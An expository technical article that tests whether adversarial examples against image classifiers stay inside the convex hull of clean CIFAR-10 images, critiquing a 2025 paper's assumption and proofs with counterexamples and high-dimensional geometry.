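# Whether adversarial examples stay inside the convex hull of clean training images

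## Adversarial examples, convex combinations and convex hulls

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts images into classes, mislabels it. For example, an attacker might change each pixel of a correctly labeled cat photo by an amount too small for a person to notice, so that the classifier labels it "dog". The convex hull of the classifier's training photos is the set of all their weighted averages, such as a blend of 60% of one photo, 30% of another and 10% of a third. The altered cat photo is inside this hull if one of these blends matches it at every pixel. *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) assumes that, for a reasonably robust classifier, attacked images stay inside a convex hull of clean images.

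### Attacks and their budgets

Images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, are 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel. Each image is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a 3,072-dimensional space called pixel space. A clean example is an unaltered image x from such a dataset. An attack adds a perturbation δ to x, and the perturbation budget ε is the maximum allowed size of δ.

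The size of a change depends on the norm, the rule for measuring length. The L0 norm counts the altered pixels. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe an L∞ budget as a limit on each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change. For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues use a budget of 8/255, on a scale where every colour value runs from 0 to 1. An attack that changes every one of the 3,072 values by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of 8/255 × √3072, about 1.74, so a change that is tiny in each coordinate can still be a fair distance overall.

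Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use a strict definition. Given an image that the classifier gets right, an adversarial example is any valid image within distance ε of it that the classifier puts in a different class. Wang and colleagues use the term more loosely, for the image within the allowed distance that maximizes the loss (a measure of how wrong the classifier's answer is). They count this image as adversarial even if the classifier still gets it right, which often happens with robust models.

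Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, the direction in pixel space in which the loss rises fastest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. FGSM takes one step, moving every pixel value up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss, so that x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves the image back to the nearest point within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

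Two other attacks search for the smallest change that works. *DeepFool* (2015) approximates the boundaries between classes as flat, steps onto the nearest one, and repeats until the class changes. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the length of δ plus a constant c times a penalty that is zero or below exactly when the classifier picks the attacker's target class; a binary search finds a good c. Both attacks tend to stop just past the decision boundary, where the classifier switches class, while PGD keeps raising the loss for as long as its budget and steps allow. How far an attacked image moves therefore depends on the attack as well as the model.

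AutoAttack combines four attacks and requires no tuning: two improved versions of PGD, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and a method that queries the model without using gradients. Croce and Hein, who developed it, ran it on more than 50 published classifiers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM and cut the error rate on attacked handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues wrote the method as a problem with two layers:

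minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label and L for the loss. The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the model against it. Using PGD for the inner step, their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against a PGD attacker with full access to the model. Models trained this way are the usual example of the "reasonably robust" classifier in the hull assumption.

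### Weighted averages and hulls

A convex combination is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. Take three points in the plane, A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (0, 4). Weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ give

½ · (0, 0) + ¼ · (4, 0) + ¼ · (0, 4) = (1, 1).

The convex hull of the three points, the set of all their convex combinations, is the filled triangle. Wang and colleagues use a construction on a triangle to show why weights exist for every point in it. A line from C through (1, 1) meets the side AB at (4/3, 0), which is ⅔ of A plus ⅓ of B. The point (1, 1) is in turn ¾ of that meeting point plus ¼ of C. Multiplying out gives weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ on A, B and C again.

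A vertex, or corner, is a point of the set that is not a convex combination of the others. A, B and C are vertices. A fourth point, D = (1, 1), would not be a vertex because it is a convex combination of A, B and C, so adding it to the set would not change the hull.

If the weights can be negative but must still sum to one, they can reach points outside the triangle. For example, −½ · A + ¾ · B + ¾ · C gives (3, 3). The points that such weights can reach make up the affine span, the smallest flat space that contains the set. For this triangle, the affine span is the whole plane. If the same triangle lies on a table in three-dimensional space, its affine span is only the plane of the table top, and no such weights reach a point one centimetre above it. A point outside the hull can therefore be either inside the affine span or outside it. The second case matters for images because N points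 span at most N − 1 dimensions, so a few hundred photographs span far fewer than 3,072.

A convex combination of photographs looks like a multiple exposure. Averaging a photograph of a cat with one of a lorry, for example, produces an overlay of the two. The overlay is in the hull but doesn't look like a natural image, which is one reason to distinguish the hull from the data manifold, the curved surface on which natural images are supposed to lie. Carathéodory's theorem states that in d dimensions every point of a hull is a convex combination of at most d + 1 of the original points. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so every point in the hull of the 50,000 training images is a convex combination of at most 3,073 of them.

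### Testing membership and measuring distance

Whether a point p lies in the hull of a given set is a question that a computer can settle. Filippozzi, Gonçalves and Santos (2021), in *First-order methods for the convex hull membership problem*, write it as a linear feasibility problem. Put the points side by side as the columns of a matrix V and look for a list of weights w such that

V w = p, the weights sum to 1, and every weight is at least 0.

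For p = (1, 1) and the triangle above, the two coordinates give 4w_B = 1 and 4w_C = 1, so w_B = w_C = ¼, which leaves w_A = ½. All three weights are non-negative, so p is inside the triangle. For q = (3, 3), the same method gives w_B = w_C = ¾, which leaves w_A = −½. This is the only solution and it includes a negative weight, so q is outside.

If no weights produce a point, a hyperplane (in the plane, a line) separates it from the set. Here the line x + y = 5 separates q from A, B and C, because x + y is 6 at q, 0 at A, and 4 at both B and C. Any weighted average of 0, 4 and 4 is at most 4, so no convex combination of the three points equals q. Either answer is easy to check, because a list of weights proves that a point is inside the hull and a separating hyperplane proves that it is outside.

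To find out how far outside, drop the demand that V w equal the point and ask for the nearest miss:

minimise ‖V w − q‖², where the weights sum to 1 and every weight is at least 0.

This is a constrained least-squares problem. Without the constraint on the sum, w_B and w_C would each be ¾. Because the weights must sum to 1, the best choice is 0 for A and ½ each for B and C. The nearest point of the triangle to q is therefore (2, 2). The squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2, so the distance is √2, about 1.41.

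Filippozzi and colleagues also analyse the Triangle Algorithm, which handles both problems geometrically. It starts at the member of the set closest to q. B and C tie, so this example starts at B. The algorithm then looks for a pivot, a member of the set at least as close to q as to the current position. C qualifies, at 3.16 from q and 5.66 from B. The algorithm moves along the segment from B to C to the point nearest q, which is (2, 2). It finds no pivot there, because A, B and C are all closer to (2, 2) than to q. This proves that q is outside the convex hull. The perpendicular bisector of the segment from (2, 2) to q is x + y = 5, the same separating line as before.

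Small perturbations make hull membership harder to test in practice. Numerical tests count a point as inside if it lies within a tolerance of the hull. The Triangle Algorithm, for example, accepts a point once it finds a convex combination of the set's members that is closer to the point than a preset fraction of R, the distance from the point to the farthest member. With a loose tolerance, it could accept an attacked image that lies just outside the hull. The bound on the number of steps needed to prove a point outside also rises with (R/Δ)², where Δ is the point's distance to the hull, so halving that distance quadruples the bound.

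Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, applied the same two computations to real image datasets, using a separating hyperplane to test membership in the hull and constrained least squares to measure distance to it. For CIFAR-10, the matrix contains 50,000 images of 3,072 values each. To save time, Yousefzadeh first solved the problem on part of the training set, then used each solution as the starting point for a larger part until all the images were included. The solutions use few training images. For one test image, the nearest point of the hull was a convex combination of just 26 training images, far below Carathéodory's upper bound.

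### What has to be fixed before the question has an answer

Whether an adversarial image lies inside the convex hull is a complete question only if we specify which points form the hull, in which space, and whether the original image comes from the training set or the test set.

Adding points to a set can enlarge its convex hull but never shrink it. The hull of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images contains the hull of the training cats, which contains the hull of the cats in one batch. An adversarial cat image could be inside the largest of these hulls and outside the other two. Yousefzadeh uses the whole training set, and also cites earlier work with one hull per class, which used the distances to those hulls to predict the label correctly for more than 98.5% of test digits. Wang and colleagues form the hull from the same clean examples that are attacked.

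Whether an image lies in the convex hull depends on the space, because a neural network is nonlinear. Each layer turns an image into a list of activations, and the activations of a late layer give the image's position in feature space. A point can be inside the hull in input space but outside it in feature space, or the reverse. In a toy network whose input is a single number x, two units output max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The inputs −1 and 1 become (0, 1) and (1, 0). The input 0 lies halfway between them, but it becomes (0, 0), which is outside their hull in feature space, the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0). If the network has only the first unit, the input −5 is outside the interval from −1 to 1, but its output is 0, the same as for −1, so it is inside the hull in feature space.

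A training image is always in the convex hull of the training set, with weight one on itself and zero on every other image. An attack on it therefore starts in the hull, and the L2 distance from the perturbed image to the hull cannot exceed the L2 length of the perturbation. A test image is not one of the points that form the hull and may already lie outside it, in which case the adversarial example is in the hull only if the perturbation moves it into the hull.

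### A different hull in robustness certification

Certification methods try to prove that no attack within a budget can change a classifier's answer on a given image. They also use convex sets, but build them from perturbed versions of that one image. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, enclosed all the final-layer activations that these perturbations can produce in a larger convex region and checked whether the class could change anywhere in it. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, studied attacks that alter only a few pixels. The set of images these attacks can reach is not convex, unlike the sets allowed by L2 and L∞ budgets, so they worked out its exact convex hull. This hull contains every permitted attack by construction, whether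 or not any of them is a blend of clean images.

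## The convex-hull assumption and the proof that uses it

Wang and colleagues state the assumption in an appendix, under the label A.2. They consider a classification model "with certain robustness", such as an adversarially trained one, and an attack that turns clean examples x₁, …, x_N into adversarial examples x′₁, …, x′_N. They assume that every adversarial example lies in the convex hull of x₁, …, x_N. They use this assumption to argue that attacks make images statistically more alike. That argument is also the basis for their defence, a module that adds random variation back to a network's features.

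### What the assumption covers and what supports it

As worded, the assumption sets no minimum for N, the number of images that are attacked and also form the hull. With one image, the hull is just that image, so the assumption would mean that no attack can change it. With two images, every attacked image would have to be a blend of the two. The assumption is therefore plausible only for large sets.

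Wang and colleagues also give no threshold for "certain robustness". They say the assumption "intuitively holds with a high probability", but they don't specify whether the randomness comes from the choice of images, the training of the model or the attack. The phrase "with a high probability" also appears in all three of their results.

The paper supports the assumption with a short argument and a two-dimensional drawing. An attack usually moves an image towards the decision boundary with another class. That class's images lie on the other side, so a small step in that direction should end between the two groups, inside the hull. This would be correct if the attack moved the image x straight towards another clean image z, because the result would be x′ = (1 − t)x + tz for some t between 0 and 1, which is a convex combination of x and z.

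The shortest path to a decision boundary doesn't have to lead towards any image on the other side. Suppose all the clean images lie on a table top in three-dimensional space, with cats around (−1, 0, 0) and dogs around (1, 0, 0). A classifier computes x + 5z, where z is the height above the table, and answers "dog" if the result is positive. It classifies all the clean images correctly because they all have z = 0. The shortest path from the cat at (−1, 0, 0) to the boundary ends at about (−0.96, 0, 0.19). This moves the cat 0.04 towards the dogs and 0.19 straight up, out of the hull, in a direction that a two-dimensional drawing of the table top would leave out.

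The example also shows why robustness might matter. The height z doesn't improve accuracy on clean images and makes the classifier easier to attack, so adversarial training should push its coefficient down from 5 towards 0. If the coefficient reached exactly 0, the attack would move along the table towards the dogs, but at 0.1 it would still rise slightly, and any rise takes it out of the hull. In this example, robust training therefore gives a reason to expect attacked images *near* the hull, but the assumption requires them to be in it.

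### The argument, premise by premise

Write each clean image as a row of a matrix X, and each attacked image as a row of X′. If the assumption holds, there is an N × N matrix of weights W such that

X′ = WX, where no weight is negative and each row of W sums to 1.

Row i of W contains the weights that combine the clean training images into attacked image i. Wang and colleagues also require every weight to be strictly below 1, so an attack cannot leave an image at a corner of the hull unchanged.

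The proof then uses two numbers for each image. The feature mean μᵢ is the average of the image's d entries, and the feature variance σᵢ² measures how far those entries spread around that average. If the entries are pixel values, the feature mean is the image's average brightness and the feature variance reflects its contrast. Averaging is linear, so the feature means combine with the same weights as the images, giving μ′ = Wμ.

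The rest of the argument runs as follows.

1. An attack with t steps multiplies X by one weight matrix after another, so X′ = W_t … W₂W₁X.
2. The product of two permitted weight matrices is also a permitted weight matrix (Lemma A.3).
3. As the number of steps grows, the product converges to a matrix whose rows are all the same (Lemma A.4). Every image then has the same recipe, so all the images end up at one point.
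4. The attack leaves the average of the feature means unchanged.
5. A real attack stops somewhere on the way to that single point, so it shrinks the differences between images part of the way.

The paper concludes that, under attack, three quantities each fall with high probability: the variance of the feature means across images (Proposition 2.1), the average feature variance (2.2), and the variance of the feature variances across images (2.3).

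Lemma A.3 is correct, since a blend of blends is itself a blend. The trouble starts with the way the argument treats steps.

### What a many-step attack has to satisfy

Even if the assumption holds after every step of a PGD attack, it only guarantees that each intermediate image is inside the convex hull of the clean images. The product W₂W₁ requires more than that, because every image after the second step must be inside the hull of the images that the first step produced. The same applies to each later step and the one before it.

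For example, an attack on two single-pixel images with values 0 and 1 might move them to 0.2 and 0.8 in its first step, then to 0.1 and 0.9 in its second. All four values lie between 0 and 1, so the assumption holds after both steps. But 0.1 doesn't lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so no permitted W₂ exists. PGD can easily make such moves, because bringing an image back within the budget can move it outwards again.

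Suppose anyway that every step does satisfy the stronger condition. Lemma A.4 still fails. Let W average images 1 and 2, and separately average images 3 and 4:

| | Clean image 1 | Clean image 2 | Clean image 3 | Clean image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked image 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Attacked image 2 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Attacked image 3 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Attacked image 4 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

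Every row of W sums to 1 and every weight is below 1. After one application of W, images 1 and 2 are equal, and so are images 3 and 4, so further applications change nothing. The first column stays at ½, ½, 0, 0, and the four images stay at two separate points. An attack that mixed cats only with dogs and lorries only with cars would behave this way.

The proof of the lemma wrongly uses one symbol for two different quantities. Wang and colleagues correctly show that the smallest weight in each column of the product never falls and the largest never rises, so both converge. To show that their limits are equal, they introduce a number λ₁ between 0 and 1 to measure how close the smallest weight is to its limit. They then use λ₁ again for the fraction of the gap between the smallest and largest weights that the next step closes. These two numbers need not be equal, and in the example above the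 second is 0 at every step after the first.

The lemma can fail even if all the images are connected. Suppose each step mixes a small share of each of two images into the other, with a share of ¼ at the first step, ⅛ at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. The distance between the images shrinks by factors of ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, whose product is about 0.29, so the images never come closer than about 29% of their original distance. A minimum amount of mixing would be enough to make them converge. If every image received at least a fixed share c of the same image at every step, the largest distance between any two images in the set would shrink by at least the factor 1 − c each time, and the images would converge.

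A perturbation budget rules out total collapse. At 8/255, two clean images that differ by more than 16/255 in any colour value can never meet, because each can move at most 8/255 towards the other. Wang and colleagues accept that total collapse "will never happen" in a real attack, and treat the lemma as a guide to what happens earlier. It is a poor guide because, even where it holds, it describes only the end of the images' movement, while the propositions are about the first small part.

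### Permitted weights that increase the variance

For Proposition 2.1, Wang and colleagues use the premise that the average of the feature means stays the same. The change in variance then simplifies to

var(μ) − var(μ′) = (1/N) · μᵀ(I − WᵀW)μ = (1/N) · Σ (1 − λₖ)zₖ².

Here the λₖ are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a vector along N perpendicular directions, and zₖ is the component of μ along the k-th direction. Each eigenvalue below 1 contributes to a decrease in variance, and each one above 1 to an increase.

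The eigenvalues are never negative and their sum is at most N. Wang and colleagues reason that repeated steps turn more and more of them into zeros, which makes more terms positive, so the total is positive "with a high probability". But the limit on the sum still allows some eigenvalues to rise well above 1 while others fall to zero. The largest is at least 1 for every permitted W, because W leaves a list of equal numbers unchanged.

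Four images are enough to show the variance rising. Let their feature means be −1, 0, 0 and 1 (measured from the average of the set, so negative values are possible), and let the weights be these:

| | Clean image 1 | Clean image 2 | Clean image 3 | Clean image 4 | Feature mean before | Feature mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked image 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Attacked image 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
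| Attacked image 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Attacked image 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

All the conditions hold: no weight is negative, every weight is below 1, each row sums to 1, and the average is 0 before and after. The variance rises from (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5 before the attack to 0.9² = 0.81 after it, because the two middle images move out much farther than the two outer ones move in. This happens even though the eigenvalues of WᵀW are 1.64, 1.64, 0 and 0, so half of them are already zero, consistent with the proof.

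Images 2 and 3 arguably move much too far here for a small perturbation, and the proof assumes that the first weight matrix has full rank (no row is a combination of the others), which this one doesn't. An example with smaller movements avoids both problems. Its four attacked images have the weights (0.99, 0.01, 0, 0), (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0.8, 0.2) and (0, 0, 0.01, 0.99). This matrix has full rank, no feature mean moves by more than 0.2, and the average is still 0. The feature means become −0.99, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.99, and their variance rises from 0.5 to about 0.51.

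These are exceptions to a proposition that only claims high probability, so it matters how Wang and colleagues arrive at the probability. In their geometric interpretation, the variance falls whenever the list μ′, seen as a point in N-dimensional space, lies inside the sphere around the origin that passes through μ. The weights keep each attacked feature mean between the smallest and largest clean means, so μ′ must lie in a hypercube. Wang and colleagues say that at least half of this hypercube is always inside the sphere, and illustrate this with four two-dimensional drawings.

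The statement is true in two dimensions but badly wrong with many images. Wang and colleagues treat feature means as approximately Gaussian, and 10,000 draws from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 typically run from about −3.9 to 3.9. A point picked uniformly at random from the corresponding hypercube has coordinates with a variance of about 3.9²/3, or roughly 5. Almost all of the hypercube therefore lies outside the sphere, in the region where the variance rises. But attacks don't pick points uniformly from a hypercube, so this doesn't show that they usually increase the variance. The share of volume would also be weak evidence about attacks if it favoured the proposition.

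Proposition 2.2 relies on 2.1, and its proof has a further gap. The proof compares feature variances before and after the attack using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which guarantees that the average of some squares is at least the square of the average. But it applies the inequality to an expression that contains I − WᵀW, where the inequality is guaranteed only if no eigenvalue of WᵀW exceeds 1. An example with two-pixel images and the weights from the last table shows what can go wrong. The clean images are (0, 1), (½, ½), (½, ½) and (1, 0), and the attacked images are (0.05, 0.95) twice and (0.95, 0.05) twice. Every feature mean stays at ½, so the variance of the means doesn't change and Proposition 2.1 holds. However, the average feature variance rises from 0.125 to about 0.20 because the two flat grey images gain contrast.

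For Proposition 2.3, Wang and colleagues calculate only that the variance of the feature variances approaches zero as the number of steps goes to infinity. This calculation depends on Lemma A.4. They infer from it that the variance probably falls along the way, but it could rise first, and if it starts at zero, it can only stay there or rise.

### A condition that repairs part of the proof

Proposition 2.1 becomes true, with no need for a probability, if the columns of W sum to 1 as well as the rows. The proof takes three lines. The square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares, so

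(μ′ᵢ)² ≤ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ μⱼ².

Adding this up over all the attacked images gives

Σᵢ (μ′ᵢ)² ≤ Σⱼ (Σᵢ wᵢⱼ) μⱼ² = Σⱼ μⱼ²,

because the sum in brackets is the total of column j, which is 1. The same condition keeps the average of the feature means fixed, so that no longer has to be a separate premise, and the variance cannot rise. The condition also brings every eigenvalue of WᵀW down to 1 or less, which closes the gap in the proof of Proposition 2.2.

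Proposition 2.3 still fails. The two-pixel images (0, 0.8), (0.8, 0), (0.2, 1) and (1, 0.2) all have a feature variance of 0.16, so the variance of their feature variances is zero. Suppose each of the first two is replaced by their average, and each of the other two by a mix of ¾ itself and ¼ the other. The rows and columns of the weight matrix all sum to 1, but the feature variances become 0, 0, 0.04 and 0.04, so their variance is no longer zero.

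A column total is the amount that one clean image contributes to all the attacked images combined. In the counterexample, the column totals are 1.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.8, so the two extreme images contribute nine times as much as the two in the middle. The repair requires every column total to be exactly 1, which would need to be justified.

The columns all sum to 1 in a symmetrical case, such as a set with as many cats as dogs in which every cat moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the average dog and every dog moves the same fraction towards the average cat. With ten classes, the moves between classes are unlikely to be so balanced. If attacks turn cats, deer and horses into dogs more often than they turn dogs into anything else, the dog images contribute more than their share.

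A second way to justify column totals of 1 is to assume that the attack leaves the average of the whole set unchanged at every pixel, and that no clean image lies in the affine span of the others. Any other totals would then make one of the clean images a combination of the rest, with weights that sum to 1, which the second assumption rules out. The argument is valid, but it only works for small sets, since at most 3,073 CIFAR-10 images can be independent in this sense. It also assumes much more than the paper's premise, which fixes only one number, the average of the feature means. For FGSM on a batch of 128 images, ignoring values that hit the limits of the colour scale, exactly 64 images would have to go up and 64 down at each of the 3,072 colour values, and nothing about the attack ensures this.

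### What the assumption predicts about single measurements

The assumption itself has a consequence that is simple to check and needs none of the lemmas. Take any linear measurement of an image, meaning any sum of its pixel values with fixed coefficients a. For an attacked image in the hull,

a · x′ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (a · xⱼ),

which is a weighted average of the same measurement on the clean images. It can't be lower than the lowest clean value or higher than the highest. So if the assumption holds, no attack can take any linear measurement outside its range in the clean set.

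A single pixel value is a linear measurement. If the lowest value among the clean images at some pixel is 10/255 and an attack lowers it to 2/255, the attacked image is outside the hull, whatever its other pixel values are. Average brightness, the difference between two neighbouring pixels, and the score a linear classifier computes for a class are also linear measurements. Under the assumption, no attack on such a classifier could raise an image's "dog" score above the highest score of any clean image.

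A point that fails even one of these tests is outside the hull, but passing a few of them proves little. The point (3, 3) from the triangle example passes on both coordinates but fails on x + y. A point is guaranteed to be in the hull only if it passes for every choice of coefficients. Tests on single pixels can also be uninformative. If one clean image is fully dark at a pixel and another is fully bright, the clean range covers the whole colour scale, so no valid image can fall outside it. The test works better on pixels that hardly vary, such as those at the borders of handwritten-digit images.

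A batch as small as 128 images spans at most 127 of the 3,072 dimensions. That leaves at least 2,945 independent directions in which all the clean images have the same coordinate, so an attack that stays in the batch's hull cannot move at all in those directions.

The repaired version leads to a second prediction. If the columns of W sum to 1, the variance cannot rise for any linear measurement, not just the feature mean. A single direction in which the attacked images vary more than the clean ones would show that no such W exists.

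### The measured shrinkage

Wang and colleagues also examined how attacks affect a real network. They used a PreAct ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with MLCAT-WP, a variant of adversarial training. They attacked it with 100 steps of PGD under an L∞ budget of 8/255, each step a tenth of the budget, and with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, for which they give the same attack strength. For both clean and attacked images, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the network's internal activations, averaged over 512 channels (the separate grids of activations within a layer), and plotted the results as smoothed distribution curves.

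Under both attacks, the feature means and standard deviations varied less from image to image. With PGD, the distribution of means narrowed steadily over the steps, while its centre hardly moved. The standard deviations also became smaller on average. These results match the pattern that the three propositions describe, and the steady centre fits the premise that the average stays fixed, at least for this model.

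The pattern is weak evidence for the hull assumption, though, because images can become more alike in one respect and still leave the hull. If points on a table are moved closer together and all lifted by one centimetre, their spread across the table falls, but every point is now outside the original hull. The feature mean is only one direction out of a great many. The opposite result would not have counted against the assumption either, since the weights in the counterexample satisfy it and still increase the variance.

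Another problem is that the assumption is about examples and the proof averages their entries, while the measurements come from a hidden layer. Blends in pixel space need not stay blends in a hidden layer, so X′ = WX for the pixels doesn't imply μ′ = Wμ for the latent features. The proof would apply to the measured quantities only if the assumption held separately in the latent space.

### Other explanations for the shrinkage

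A simpler explanation doesn't depend on where the attacked image lies in pixel space. To raise the loss, an attack has to weaken the evidence for the correct class or strengthen the evidence for a wrong one. For example, channels that respond strongly to a clean cat might respond less after the attack, while some channels that respond to dogs respond slightly more. The overall mean can then stay about the same while the gap between strong and weak responses shrinks, which lowers the standard deviation. If the images with the most distinctive responses lose the most distinctiveness, the differences between images shrink too.

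Wang and colleagues themselves describe a similar effect in a small network with ordinary training on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where FGSM made the significant points of the feature maps harder to distinguish from the background. This could explain the lower contrast without any convex combinations.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) fits this account. It separates adversarial bugs, which are attacks that exploit quirks of one particular model, from attacks that use non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can alter. In CIFAR-10 experiments with a ResNet-50, many weak attacks were bugs, while stronger ones mainly used non-robust features. Attacks on adversarially trained models also mainly used non-robust features above a certain perturbation size. An attack that adds faint dog patterns to a cat image would bring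 the two classes closer together in the network's features, but those patterns could be quite unlike anything obtained by blending whole photographs. A mixture in feature space is therefore not evidence of a mixture in pixel space.

The disturbance may also be concentrated in a few features. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues found in *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement* that perturbations confuse certain latent features, which widens the gap between clean and attacked samples. An average over 512 channels could hide this, because a large change in a few channels can produce the same average as a slight shrinkage in all of them.

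Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found the opposite of shrinkage in *USAD*, which presents a method for detecting attacks from the statistics of a batch of images. Their attacked batches had markedly higher variance than clean ones in the features of the classifier's next-to-last layer. They say that attacked examples "may become more or less dispersed" than clean ones, which agrees with the general claim that attacks shift feature statistics, but not with the claim that the shift always goes in one direction.

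The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because they use different measures, and the same movement of images could raise one and lower the other. Wang and colleagues take one average per image and measure how much it varies. The variance in *USAD* is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of images, where similarity comes from a Gaussian kernel, a formula that gives 1 for identical features and drops towards 0 as they move apart. If the images form two tight clusters of equal size, far from each other, about half of all pairs have a similarity near 1 and half near 0, so this variance is about ½. If an attack then scatters the images along the line between the clusters, far enough apart that few pairs are still similar, the kernel variance rises towards 1, even though every image stays inside the hull and the ordinary variance along the line falls.

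How the model was trained could matter as well. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025), a paper on choosing training data, reports that 12 directions capture 95% of the variance in the 512-dimensional next-to-last layer of a ResNet-18 after ordinary training, compared with 143 after adversarial training against PGD at 8/255. Features concentrated in 12 directions leave far more unused directions in which an attack can move outside the hull. The curves from the MLCAT-WP model are therefore weak evidence about ordinary networks, and the propositions, which are stated for "a classification model" without restriction, are broader than both the assumption and the measurements.

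## Why clean images are corners of their own convex hull

Wang and colleagues support the convex-hull assumption with a two-dimensional drawing. This is misleading because most points of a large two-dimensional sample lie well inside its hull, so a small enough step in any direction stays inside. In thousands of dimensions, nearly every point of a random sample is a vertex of the hull, and most small steps from a vertex leave it.

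### From a few corners to nothing but corners

Rényi and Sulanke (1963), in *On the Convex Hull of n Randomly Chosen Points I*, calculated the expected number of convex hull vertices for n random points in the plane. If the points are spread evenly over a disc, this number grows only as the cube root of n. For 50,000 points, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, their formulas give about 125 vertices for a disc, 29 for a square and 16 for a two-dimensional normal (Gaussian) distribution. In all three cases, more than 99.7% of the points are interior.

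A point drawn from a Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every coordinate, lies close to √3072, or about 55, from the centre, because its squared coordinates average about 1. In a sample of 50,000 such points, we can choose one and project the other 49,999 onto the line from the centre through it. Their projections follow a one-dimensional standard normal distribution, and the farthest reaches about 4.2. A hyperplane perpendicular to the line at a distance of 30 therefore separates the chosen point from all the others. No weighted average of the others can cross it, so the chosen point is a vertex of the convex hull. The same reasoning applies to each of the other points.

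Bárány and Füredi (1988) showed in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* that if fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d points are drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, the probability that all of them are vertices of their convex hull tends to 1 as d grows. This threshold is about 50,000 points at d = 42 (2²¹/42 = 49,932) and about 10^459 points at d = 3,072.

The theorem is asymptotic, so it guarantees nothing at any particular dimension d. *Linear and Fisher Separability of Random Points in the d-dimensional Spherical Layer* (Sidorov and Zolotykh, 2020) proves a bound for every dimension. If n points are drawn uniformly from a ball, they are all vertices of their convex hull with probability above 1 − n(n − 1)/2^d. For 50,000 points, this bound passes 99% at 38 dimensions. At 3,072 dimensions, the chance that at least one point fails to be a vertex is below 10^−915.

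Their proof takes the centre of the ball as the origin and considers any weighted average y of the sample points x₁, …, xₙ. Then y · y is the same weighted average of the numbers y · xᵢ, so at least one of those numbers is as large as y · y. Therefore y lies in the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre to that xᵢ, and the n smaller balls together cover the hull. Each has at most half the radius of the original ball, and so at most 1/2^d of its volume. A new random point therefore lands in the hull with probability at most n/2^d. Applying this to each of the n points in turn, with the other n − 1 forming the hull, gives the bound.

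The proof also shows why a new point and a sample point need different thresholds. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) quote Bárány and Füredi's theorem as saying that a new point almost surely lands inside the hull once the sample exceeds 2^(d/2)/d. That can't be right, because with 50,000 points in 42 dimensions, just above that threshold, the chance that a new point lands inside is less than one in 87 million. Pivovarov proved that the hull fills most of the ball only with roughly d^(d/2) points, or about 10^34 for d = 42, and *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) builds on this result. The correction strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion that new data almost never fall inside the training hull.

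Alexander Gorban, Ivan Tyukin and colleagues developed similar results, called stochastic separation theorems. They wanted to correct the errors of a trained AI system without retraining it, by finding a hyperplane that separates one mistake from all the cases the system handles correctly. Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016) state in *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* that in high dimensions, with probability close to 1, every point in the sample is a vertex of the convex hull, meaning that it is not a convex combination of the others. Gorban and Tyukin (2017) show in *Stochastic Separation Theorems* that if 2.7 million points are drawn uniformly from a ball in 100 dimensions, all of them are vertices with probability above 99%.

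### Photographs are not random points in a ball

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, colour values lie between 0 and 1, and photographs of the same kind of object resemble each other. None of this is true of points drawn uniformly from a ball, so the theorems apply to photographs only by analogy.

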